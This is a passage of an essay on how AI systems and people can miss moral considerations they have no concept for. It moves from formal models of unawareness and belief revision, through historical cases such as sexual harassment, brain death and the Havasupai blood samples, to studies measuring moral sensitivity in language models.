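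4. By necessitation, she does know Ω. This is a contradiction, so she was never unaware of *E*.

In symbols, *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω) = ∅.

Dropping necessitation doesn't help much. If the agent still knows everything that follows from what she knows, then being unaware of one thing means she knows nothing. Rathke keeps the model and weakens necessitation by subtracting from *K*(*E*) the states where the agent is unaware of *E*. In the version with the cat, however, Watson then knows nothing on a quiet night, because Ω was the only event he knew.

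Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the states, which have to serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. An agent who is unaware of something should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

The theorem is about a modelling tool. KU introspection assumes that an AI system cannot name its missing concept, so the theorem does not prove this. The argument for the assumption is that an agent who knew she was unaware of a particular possibility would have that possibility in mind, and so would not be unaware of it.

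### What Fritz and Lederman dispute

Many economists concluded from the theorem that standard models cannot represent unawareness, but Fritz and Lederman (2015) dispute this inference in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. They distinguish real states, which represent situations the analyst wants to describe, from states included only to record what the agent considers possible. For example, an economist modeling rational traders who doubt each other's rationality has to include states with irrational traders, without predicting that any trader will be irrational. The three conditions are plausible for real states, but the proof applies them to all states.

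Fritz and Lederman use the conditions themselves to argue for exempting some states. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the agent doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of *E*. Models represent a failure to know something by including a state in which it is false. This model must therefore include a state in which she does know that she is unaware of *E*, and that state violates KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model in which necessitation holds at every state and the three conditions hold at the real state, where the agent is unaware of an event. Dekel and colleagues make a similar exemption in their proposed repair, which allows "*p* or not *p*" to fail in states that only represent the agent's view.

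This objection to the theorem seems sound, but Fritz and Lederman then prove a new theorem that needs only the real states. It assumes that an agent who is aware of not-*p* is also aware of *p*, and that an agent who is aware of a conjunction is also aware of its parts. If the agent is aware of some event *E*, then she is aware of Ω, because *E* = *E* ∩ Ω, and so she is aware of its negation ∅. But ∅ = ∅ ∩ *F* for every event *F*, so she is aware of every event.

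Whether someone aware of a conjunction must also be aware of its parts depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three meanings: attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They reject the assumption for the first two. In a standard model, "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", because neither is true in any state. Somebody without the concept of a black hole can conceive of the contradiction about sheep, and therefore of the one about black holes, even though she cannot conceive of its parts. One could equally take the example as a reason to distrust models that treat the two contradictions as the same event.

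Their distinction is useful for the hospital's system whichever model one prefers. If the system has no feature for where donors live, it cannot conceive of the valley as a consideration. If it stores the district but gives it no weight, its failure is closer to inattention, and the argument for KU introspection loses much of its force. A program could then list the features the system stores but never uses. The list might have thousands of entries, with nothing to mark the one that matters, but it would include "home district".

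### Richer and poorer vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) keeps all three conditions but replaces the single set of states with many sets, called spaces, each written in its own vocabulary. The spaces form a lattice, an ordering in which some have richer vocabularies than others. A projection maps each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer one that remains when the extra words are deleted.

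Two facts are enough to describe the valley study. Let *c* mean that the donors' consent covers the use, and *v* that the finding bears on a community. There are four spaces:

- the richest, with the states (*c*, *v*), (*c*, ¬*v*), (¬*c*, *v*) and (¬*c*, ¬*v*)
- one that mentions only consent, with (*c*) and (¬*c*)
- one that mentions only the community, with (*v*) and (¬*v*)
- one with no vocabulary and a single blank state.

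An event is now the set of all states where a description is true, drawn from every space that can express that description. "The finding bears on a community" is true in (*v*), (*c*, *v*) and (¬*c*, *v*), and its negation is true in (¬*v*), (*c*, ¬*v*) and (¬*c*, ¬*v*). The other three states, (*c*), (¬*c*) and the blank one, belong to neither event because the description can't be expressed in their spaces.

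The true state of the valley study is (*c*, *v*). Three different systems might face it:

| System | States it considers possible | Knows whether a community is affected | Knows that it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | (*c*, *v*) | Yes | Does not apply |
| Uncertain | (*c*, *v*) and (*c*, ¬*v*) | No | Yes |
| Unaware | (*c*) | No | No |

A referral rule can detect the uncertain system's conflict between two states. The hospital's system is the unaware one. It considers only one state possible, and as far as it can tell, its description is complete. The four-step argument no longer leads to a contradiction, because the event in step 3 holds only in the six states whose vocabulary includes *v*. The unaware system can fail to know that event while still knowing everything its own vocabulary makes certain.

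Heifetz and colleagues wanted a model in which agents can reason about one another's unawareness. Schipper's (2014) survey of the field, *Awareness*, uses the running example of a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's consideration, but each knows what the other is missing. Similarly, a committee member from the valley can know which consideration the hospital's system lacks, even though the system cannot. The system also could not draw the lattice above, because drawing it requires the word *v*.

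### "Something is missing" and "this is missing"

"There is some consideration I lack" and "I lack this consideration" sound alike, but only the former can be a piece of knowledge. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, developed a logic that can express the difference. It gives each agent a list of the sentences she is aware of. She explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible and it is on her list. Write *A* for "she is aware that" and *X* for "she explicitly knows that". The two claims are then

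*X*(∃*x* ¬*A x*) and ∃*x X*(¬*A x*).

On the left, the agent knows that there is some sentence she is unaware of, while on the right, there is a particular sentence that she knows she is unaware of.

Many models assume that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Under this assumption, if she explicitly knew that she was unaware of *v*, she would be aware of the sentence "I am unaware of *v*". She would then be aware of *v*, so the sentence would be false. The claim on the right therefore fails for every basic proposition. The argument doesn't apply to the claim on the left because that claim has a variable in place of the missing proposition's name.

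In Halpern and Rêgo's main example, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist because she knows the oncologist is aware of things that could help, though she has never thought of them and can't say what they are. Fritz and Lederman get the same result without using lists of sentences. In one of their standard models, the agent knows that she is unaware of something, but there is no particular thing she knows she is unaware of. Since the rival approaches agree on this result, it is more secure than the theorem they disagree about.

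The original logic could not represent an agent who was unsure whether her awareness was complete. All the states an agent considered possible shared one language, and she was aware of the same sentences in each, so she always knew whether she was missing any. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fixed this by letting each state have its own language. An agent can then be unsure whether her vocabulary covers everything there is to say. A realistic AI system would be in this position, and could assign a probability to its vocabulary having a gap.

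### Why a known gap does not select a case

Such a probability affects all similar cases equally, so it cannot make the hospital's system refer the valley study and approve other applications with the same description. Suppose the system is 98% confident in an approval, and count a mistake as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.1. Let *r* be the share of such approvals that would turn out wrong because of a consideration the system lacks. The expected loss from acting alone is then 1 − 0.98(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1%, the loss is about 0.03, so the system should approve all of these applications, including the valley study. If *r* is 10%, the loss is about 0.12, so it should refer them all. The switch comes at an *r* of about 8%.

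General knowledge of a gap can therefore justify a standing policy, such as more caution everywhere or human review of a random sample of cases, but it does not by itself single out any particular case. Schipper reports a parallel result in economics, by Board and Chung, that speculative trade does not occur among agents who always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. Their suspicion is general and deters them from all such trade.

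The family doctor sends the right patients to the oncologist because, beyond a general sense of her limits, she can recognise the kind of symptom that falls outside her field and knows who is likely to have the missing concepts. A referral scheme could acquire some of this knowledge from experience. Grant and Quiggin, whose argument Schipper summarises, hold that agents should infer from their own past and from other people's that they are probably unaware of something. If the hospital's committee had to add a new consideration three times in ten years, each time because of a genetic study, the system would have grounds for a higher *r* for genetic studies and might refer all of them, including the valley study. This would be a real gain, but the system would have referred the valley study because it belongs to a familiar category in which surprises are common, without noticing anything about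 the valley itself.

### How beliefs should change when the concept arrives

Suppose that someone does point out the missing consideration. Bayes' rule does not cover a possibility that the agent had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, fill the gap with their rule of fixed ratios. With π₀ for the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it, the rule for any two old events *E* and *F* is

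π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*).

Suppose the system predicts what the committee would do with an application: approve it (0.90), refuse it over consent (0.06), or refuse it because the donors are easy to identify (0.04). It then learns that the committee might also refuse a study for the sake of a community, and gives this a probability of 0.05, a number the rule does not supply. The old possibilities now share the remaining 0.95, so each is multiplied by 0.95, giving 0.855, 0.057 and 0.038. Approval is still 15 times as likely as a refusal over consent, which is still 1.5 times as likely as one over identifiability.

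The rule is attractive because it keeps old judgements useful. Karni and Vierø quote the economist Lancaster, who called a theory of consumer choice "a remarkably empty one". Under that theory, someone could know all of a consumer's preferences among existing goods and still know nothing about her preferences once a new good appeared.

The system can instead reserve some probability for a catch-all. It might start with probabilities of 0.855, 0.057 and 0.038, plus 0.05 for the catch-all. When it learns about communities, it moves 0.03 out of the catch-all without changing the other probabilities, which leaves 0.02 for anything else it may discover.

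But the size of the reserve is a guess, and a hypothesis with no content is hard to reason with. If the committee asks for a list of the donors' villages, applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of that request given "something else", which nobody can work out without knowing what the something else is. An agent with a catch-all class also would not have put the valley study in it, because the study fits a known kind of application.

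*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) proposes a more structured placeholder. Its agents have "shadow propositions", which stand for their vague idea of what they cannot articulate. When an agent discovers a new proposition, she matches it with a shadow proposition she had considered. The discovery may make her less uncertain, because she learns something about her own unawareness, or more uncertain, because she may not know how to interpret the new proposition.

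Philosophers have disputed whether the ratios should stay fixed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian practice of changing only what new experience directly affects carries over to new concepts. In the abstract of a talk on the paper at Stockholm University, they argue that reverse Bayesianism "is not generally fitting" and that the arguments for it are not compelling. They defend a more restricted principle instead.

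The hospital's records can show how a fixed ratio might go wrong. Suppose the system estimated its probabilities from 1,000 decisions, with 60 refusals over consent and 40 that it filed under identifiability. Once it has the concept of harm to a community, it can see that 30 of those 40 concerned relatives and neighbours who had never given blood, and only 10 were about identifying donors. From the same records, it now estimates that a refusal over consent is 6 times as likely as one over identifiability, up from 1.5 times.

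A defender could reply that the old category had 40 members and still has 40, now divided into 30 and 10, so no ratio between old events has changed. Whether that is right depends on whether the old word "identifiability" corresponds to the new, narrower category or to both parts together. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) uses counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani to make a similar point more generally. He separates revising what an agent is aware of from extending her beliefs to it, and argues that a rule such as reverse Bayesianism needs an account of the revision first.

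Some defenders of the rule have loosened it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent used to think possible. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who has slightly less than full confidence in her old probabilities may replace them altogether when she becomes aware of something new. He suggests this may suit ideas that transform a person's outlook, and a new moral concept could well be one.

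### What the rules leave open about value

All of these rules concern how likely something is. A value question also depends on how good or bad it would be, and the theory offers much less help with that. Karni and Vierø assume "invariant risk preferences", meaning that the agent ranks gambles over known outcomes as she did before her awareness grew. That assumption may be reasonable for money, but it is more doubtful in ethics, where someone who realizes that research can harm people outside a study may also change her mind about how much the donors' consent mattered.

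Dividing an old outcome raises a separate problem. Take the earlier class with a probability of 0.30, split into ordinary studies (0.28) and studies that affect a community (0.02), and suppose that the committee had given a study in the undivided class an average value of 10. If this was a true average over both kinds, then

10 = (14/15)*u*₁ + (1/15)*u*₂,

where *u*₁ is the value of an ordinary study and *u*₂ that of a study affecting a community. Values of 10 and 10 satisfy the equation, and so do 11 and −4, or 12 and −18. The old judgement cannot tell the system whether studies like the one in the valley are as good as any other or seriously harmful.

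Even this weak constraint assumes too much. Members who had never thought about communities were probably picturing an ordinary study, so the 10 is really *u*₁, not an average over both kinds. If they now judge that a study affecting a community is worth −20, the average for the class drops to 8, although no probability has changed. A rule that kept the old average fixed would preserve their omission. Only somebody who has considered what such a finding would do to the people in the valley can supply the −20, and the hospital's records contain no such judgement.

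## How people have noticed moral questions before they had words for them

A committee can weigh the harm to a community only if someone has thought to consider the community. People have often noticed considerations that had been missed in this way. Three cases show where the first sign of a missing moral concept can come from: a claim for unemployment benefit in New York State, the arrival of mechanical ventilators in hospitals, and a dispute over blood samples in Arizona.

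### Carmita Wood's claim

Carmita Wood started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and became an administrative assistant five years later. According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, an Oxford thesis (Clanchy, 2023), a professor kept touching her and making sexual gestures in front of her. She developed a chronic pain in her arm that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the state turned her down.

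Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. According to Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, Farley's class had compared their working lives in the autumn of 1974 and found that each of them had left or lost at least one job because of the way men behaved there. Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, planned a public meeting on the subject and coined the term "sexual harassment" while preparing the publicity. The meeting took place in Ithaca, New York, on 4 May 1975, and 275 women came.

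The transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), describes what the problem felt like to several women who had not yet compared experiences. After a secretary stopped dating her boss, he began to find fault with everything she did, and she blamed her own inability to cope with him. A former model kept silent for about two years after her employer attacked her, because she thought she must have brought it on herself. Connie Korbel, a friend of Wood's, told the meeting that she couldn't remember a job without sexual harassment and had realised this only during the opening speech.

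One woman's trouble with one man has many possible explanations, and several of these women had concluded that they were at fault. That explanation becomes much less plausible when twenty women describe the same pattern with twenty different men, and none of them had this evidence until they compared their experiences.

The official categories did not show that anything was missing. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), reported that the state had called Wood's reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". Almost any reason for leaving a job can count as personal, so her claim fit the state's scheme, just as the valley study fit the hospital's. When somebody told Cornell's director of personnel about the secretary's boss, the director asked only whether the man was touching her. The boss was abusing his power in other ways, which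 the director did not ask about.

Support organisations had a similar gap. In August 1976 the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. Baker reports that every organisation that replied had received calls about sexual coercion at work, but none had a programme for it. The calls did not fit the categories of rape or ordinary labour disputes, and nobody could see how common they were until the survey.

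In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), the philosopher Alison Jaggar called emotions "outlaw" when they conflict with a society's accepted perceptions and values, as when a woman feels afraid of sexual banter that is supposed to flatter her. Jaggar argued that such emotions can be the first sign that something is wrong with the accepted description of a situation. A person who has them alone may think she is going mad, but people who share them can begin to form a different description.

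Jaggar did not claim that all outlaw emotions are right, and strong feeling does not make them so. The men at a local factory were upset too when leaflets for the Ithaca meeting arrived. They spent the day shouting "That's sexual harassment!" as a joke, and one of them slammed a leaflet down on a woman's desk. An emotion can point to a possible moral question, but somebody still has to find out what caused the emotion.

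### Who lacked the concept

Wood's claim is the central example in Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), a book about wrongs that people suffer as knowers. Fricker calls this one hermeneutical injustice. A person suffers it when she cannot make sense of an important experience or explain it to others, in significant part because her group has little part in forming society's shared interpretations.

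Wood's case differs from testimonial injustice, in which listeners disbelieve someone out of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with the residents of Flint, Michigan, who complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water and were repeatedly dismissed. The residents had the words to describe their problem, but on Fricker's account neither Wood nor the official had a concept that fitted what had happened to her.

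If Fricker is right, concepts should be missing more often for the experiences of people who had little say in the categories that a society or a system's designers chose. Anyone looking for missing concepts can start with those experiences.

But Wood may not have lacked the concept. Rebecca Mason argued in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that people can understand their own experience well even when the dominant institutions do not. Clanchy cites Mason and two later critics for the evidence that Wood chose to take her problem to Farley's feminist group, which is hard to explain if she had no idea what kind of problem it was. José Medina has objected more generally that no society has a single stock of concepts. Small groups often work out meanings among themselves long before others adopt them.

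The early lawsuits support Mason and Medina. Baker describes six cases in which federal district courts issued opinions between 1974 and 1976, the first in August 1974, before Farley's class had met. Three of the six plaintiffs, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were African American women. Barnes and Williams worked at agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller first filed their complaints as race discrimination as well as sex discrimination. In Baker's view, knowing the law on racial harassment helped these women recognise sexual coercion at work as discrimination. They could extend a related concept they already had before they had the new term.

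Five of the six courts at first ruled against the women, on the ground that the problem was personal and had nothing to do with employment or sex discrimination. Appeal courts began to reverse these rulings in 1977. The judges who dismissed the cases had detailed descriptions of the problem, so they did not fail because the plaintiffs were unable to describe it.

Both accounts seem to be right about some of the women. Korbel apparently needed the meeting to see the pattern in her own life, while Barnes had gone to court before it took place. Wood's case is less clear. According to the press release, the agency had ruled on "sexual harassment" and its physical effects, which suggests that by then officials knew more than the word "personal" conveyed. But Farley and her colleagues wrote the release in their own new vocabulary, so it does not show what Wood had told the agency.

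The objection is important for deciding whom to ask. A scheme that refers doubtful cases to an institution's senior staff sends them to the people most likely to share its blind spots. If a computer in the benefits office had referred Wood's claim to a supervisor, the supervisor would probably have agreed that her reasons were personal. Asking women who worked in offices like hers, or people such as Barnes who knew a related area of law, would have been better. Asking the women one at a time might still have failed, since several of those in Ithaca had blamed themselves until they heard the others.

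Fricker also recommends that when a speaker struggles to explain something, listeners consider that the right concept may not exist yet and adjust how much weight they give her words. A benefits system could follow a crude version of this rule by treating a claimant's inability to say why she left a steady job as a reason to refer the claim to a human instead of refusing it.

Clanchy proposes that less should depend on whether people can make themselves understood. If Wood had received a basic income, she would not have needed to explain herself to an official. The hospital could similarly let donors withdraw their samples without giving a reason, although donors can use that right only if they know which studies the hospital is running.

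### The ventilator and the definition of death

For most of history, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to ask which of them determined whether someone was dead. After mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s, a machine could supply oxygen to a patient whose brain had permanently stopped functioning, and the heart might go on beating for days.

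Deeply unconscious patients on ventilators could not complain or compare experiences, but the doctors who looked after them felt uneasy. Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether they could switch off such a patient's ventilator, and when the patient had died. In November 1957 he replied that doctors had no duty to use extraordinary means to prolong life, and that it was for them to define the moment of death. Two years later the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in a state they named *coma dépassé*, a coma beyond coma, but they did not conclude that the patients were dead.

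In a 1958 case, meanwhile, an Arkansas court was confident about what counted as death. A car accident had killed a man and left his wife unconscious for 17 days before she died, and one party argued that the two had died at the same time. The court applied a dictionary definition under which death required the circulation of the blood to stop, and it found the argument hardly worth considering.

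In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed that doctors declare such patients dead. Its tests required that the patient:

- did not respond even to intensely painful stimuli
- did not move or breathe, including during three minutes off the ventilator
- had no reflexes.

A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors were to repeat all the tests after at least 24 hours, and to rule out low body temperature and sedatives, which can produce the same signs.

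The committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition: the burden on patients, families and hospitals, and the possibility that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier. The philosopher Hans Jonas soon objected that the demand for organs should not influence where people draw the line between life and death. His worry seems reasonable whether or not the committee drew the line correctly. A practical need can force institutions to take up a question that practitioners have worried about for a decade, but it can also bias them towards one answer.

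*Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) describes three ways technology can unsettle concepts. In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept for something new. For example, if a fetus developed in an artificial womb, removing it after forty weeks would involve one living being instead of two, and "giving birth" would not quite describe it. In an overlap, several existing concepts seem to apply and it is unclear which to use. In a misalignment, an existing concept seems to fit, but using it conflicts with what people value, and they may notice the conflict only when they reflect on it.

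The ventilated patient is best described as an overlap, because the patient is alive if judged by heartbeat but dead if judged by brain function. A referral scheme can catch an overlap relatively easily, since the two descriptions conflict and the system can refer the conflict, provided it records both. A court or a computer that checks only circulation will classify the patient as alive and find no conflict. Hopster and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which type of disruption a case belongs to, and here the answer depends partly on what the observer measures.

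*Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023) examines whether technology changes concepts themselves or only how people apply and test for them. The Harvard proposal can be read as a new idea of death or as a better test for what everyone already meant by it. If it was only a better test, a medical AI that had learned the old idea would need new measurements. If it was a new idea, somebody also had to make a value judgement that the measurements could not supply.

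### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Harmon (2010), in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA*, reported that members began giving blood to researchers at Arizona State University in 1990, hoping to learn why so many of them had diabetes. The broad consent form allowed research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood herself, attended a student's doctoral presentation at the university. The presentation had nothing to do with diabetes, and she asked whether the student had permission to use Havasupai blood.

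Researchers had used the blood samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, all highly taboo subjects for the Havasupai tribe, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explained that the migration research contradicted the teaching that the Havasupai originated in the Canyon, on which they based their sovereignty and their claim to be its guardians. The harm from such a finding affects every member of the tribe, including those who never gave blood.

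The Havasupai already had a concept for this. They responded by banishing university employees from the reservation, a punishment Harmon calls ancient. Under its procedures, the university asked individuals for consent but did not consider the interests of a people. Mason's description fits this case even better than it fits Wood's.

To get a hearing in court, tribal members put their objection in terms the law already recognized. They sued in 2004, and Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case* quotes their claim that the university had invaded both the personal privacy of members and the "cultural and religious privacy" of the tribe. Personal privacy was an established legal idea, and the claim of cultural and religious privacy extended it from individuals to the whole tribe. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal court reinstated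 it.

In a settlement on 20 April 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining blood, and help the tribe raise money for scholarships, a school and a clinic. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, observe that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent for storing samples and using them in later research. It also left open whether a finding can wrong a group. A hospital AI trained on the legal outcome would learn that something had gone badly wrong, but it could easily conclude that the remedy was a more detailed consent form.

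In Hopster and colleagues' terms, the broad consent form was a misalignment. Its wording appeared to cover at least the study of schizophrenia, so researchers could keep applying the concept of consent without difficulty. *What is conceptual disruption?* criticises accounts that understand disruption as uncertainty about how to apply a concept. This matters for referral because a system that refers cases to humans only when it is uncertain will catch some gaps and overlaps but tend to miss misalignments, which produce no uncertainty.

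Hopster and colleagues write that contact between cultures can also trigger conceptual change. Their example is Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition whose moral community includes ancestors and future generations. A philosopher raised in that tradition might be baffled that Western colleagues debate whether unborn generations have rights. The Havasupai dispute also began with contact between cultures, but it took thirteen years and depended on one tribal member happening to be in the right room.

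### Whether we are missing something terrible now

There may be many questions like Tilousi's that nobody has had occasion to ask. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and many members of society are responsible for it. He assumes moral realism, the view that a whole society can agree on a moral belief and still be mistaken.

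One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Almost every past society practised slavery, persecution or needless conquest, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Williams adds that a generation that did so would most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

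The other argument is that small doubts add up. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent judgements, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe, or that our response to world poverty is not one. The probability that all 15 are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

This figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the 15 errors could only occur together, the chance of at least one would be 5%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams points out that some do exclude each other, since we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But moral errors can also have common causes. Suppose our way of forming moral judgements has an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being poor. If it is sound, each judgement has a 1% chance of being wrong, and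 if it is poor, each has a 21% chance. Every judgement still has a 5% chance of being wrong overall, but the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 54% to about 31%. That is still far too high to ignore, and Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than 15.

The arithmetic is not relevant to omissions, because prisons, poverty, abortion and the treatment of animals are questions that people already argue about, and a referral scheme could pass them to a human as unsettled. Williams also allows for an issue that nobody has raised. His example is that one half of the human brain might contain a second, subordinate consciousness, which would mean some 300 million overlooked slaves in the United States. But he raised that issue by writing it down. Nobody can give a current example, as the logic of unawareness implies, because describing an issue raises it.

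The case for wholly unnoticed wrongs therefore rests mainly on the inductive argument. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, which discusses Williams's paper of the same name, objected that there is no one true standpoint from which to judge the past. Williams rules out this objection by assuming moral realism, so his argument will not persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

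I am more interested in a different objection, that enslaved people did not need later generations to tell them slavery was wrong. Much of the historical record shows powerful people ignoring or misunderstanding what others knew, rather than everyone lacking a concept. If the pattern continues, some people alive today know about at least one of our great wrongs and have not been heard. This prediction is more useful than Williams's because it suggests whom to ask, but it doesn't help with victims who cannot speak, such as animals, future people, or patients on ventilators.

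Williams considers hedging against each possible wrong, but rejects it as a general solution. Many mistakes have an opposite that is just as bad, precautions compete for money, and nobody can take a specific precaution against something they have never considered. He recommends faster intellectual progress and a society that can change course quickly, for example by passing laws that expire unless a legislature renews them. He is willing to consider sacrificing some privacy so that researchers can collect more social and psychological data. The Havasupai dispute is a good reason to be wary of that suggestion, and Williams concedes that such measures might later need to be reversed.

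His argument gives the hospital another general reason for caution, though not one specific to the valley study. It also supports preferring approvals that the committee can later withdraw.

### Signals an AI system could receive

Kay and colleagues use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a generative AI system lacks the concepts to interpret people's experience. In their main example, from March 2023, someone used the image generator Midjourney to make group selfies from different historical periods. The images gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors wide American smiles, and showed Aztec warriors smiling next to Spanish conquistadors. A blogger noticed the problem by comparing the images with historical photographs and with cultures that have other norms for smiling. Kay and colleagues argue that developers' safety mechanisms and the people who rate a model's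 answers fail to detect such misreadings, and that the complete absence of a culture is even harder to point out.

They attribute part of the problem to the models' lack of embodied knowledge, which people gain by living in a body and a culture. Wood's arm hurt before anyone had a word for what was happening to her. It is an open question whether an AI system could have any counterpart to that pain or to Jaggar's outlaw emotions.

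A system could still detect signs of other people's unease. Wood's medical visits, transfer request, resignation and benefit claim all left records. If 30% of the women in one office left each year, compared with 10% in similar offices, a program could detect the difference without any concept of harassment. Somebody would have to give it the records, though, and combining medical and employment files without asking the employees would repeat much of what the Havasupai objected to.

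AI may have an advantage in comparing people's accounts. The women in Ithaca had to find one another first, and the Alliance had to write to 200 organisations, whereas a widely used system can receive thousands of private accounts from people who have told nobody else. It could look for recurring descriptions within a catch-all category such as "personal reasons", but only if it keeps the descriptions. A benefits system that stored only the category would have nothing to compare. And if people take their troubles to a machine that answers each of them separately, they may never meet and discover that they have the same problem.

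An AI can even make it harder for a concept to change. Pozzi, whom Kay and colleagues cite, argues that an algorithm for scoring opioid risk determines what "addiction" and the experience of pain mean for a patient's diagnosis, without human intervention. People may also refuse to use a concept after others have explained it, as most of the judges did in the early harassment cases. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance, and Kay and colleagues expect it among the creators of AI systems too. A complaint channel will not help much if the people who run it are unwilling to learn from the complaints.

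The signal in the ventilator case, where technology separated features that had always occurred together, is probably the easiest to automate. A program can monitor pairs of features that have agreed in every past case and report the first cases in which they don't. Most of these separations will be trivial, as with the pilots' names and licences, but the program could give priority to features on which an important rule depends. Rules on inheritance, homicide and organ donation all depended on the time of death, which people judged by when the heart stopped. A beating heart in a patient with no brain activity therefore deserved attention, even from someone with no view on what death is.

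The same test could have picked out the valley study. Consent protects people well when the person who signs is the person the research describes, which would have been true of most of the hospital's earlier studies. But a genetic finding about a whole valley also describes people who didn't sign. To detect this, the system would need a field for whom the finding is about, and it only has one for who gave consent.

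## What language models notice and what they leave out

A language model that reads the whole valley application will probably represent what a finding could mean for the donors' neighbours, but a referral scheme depends on the model mentioning this without being asked. Researchers call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation "moral sensitivity", and several groups have recently tried to measure it in language models.

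Most older tests of machine ethics did not check whether a model notices moral considerations by itself. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical test question points them out. The question writer includes only the details that matter, uses verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and frames the story as a dilemma. Readers also assume that every detail is there for a reason. The question "Is it wrong to publish a finding that stigmatizes a valley?" would test a model's opinion of harm to communities, but the hospital's problem was that nobody asked it.

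### Relevant features among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues gave short stories to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to members of the public. For each story, the respondents listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion, and named any further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

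The researchers turned these choices into a score β for each respondent and fixed the public's score at 0. The probability that a rater prefers a model's answer to the human one is then 1/(1 + *e*^−β), where β is the model's score.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. Four of the six models beat the public at finding relevant features. GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.33, which means raters preferred its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task.

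For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that contained little morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at finding those features:

| Model | Published stories | New stories | Preferred to the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 41% |
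| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 47% |

GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public.

These differences are fairly small, and the comparison favored the human answers because the researchers picked the best of several for each story but used each model's first answer. Different people also wrote the human answers in the two experiments, so part of the drop could come from better human answers. The raters agreed with their own majority about 73% of the time, whereas eight people tossing coins would do so about 64% of the time.

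Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment. Either they noticed no more than the public did, or they noticed more and the raters, who were not philosophers, gave them no credit for it.

Comparing answers in pairs can reveal omissions. A rater who has never thought about communities may read an answer that mentions them and notice that the other left them out. This works only if at least one of the models or people answering mentions the consideration.

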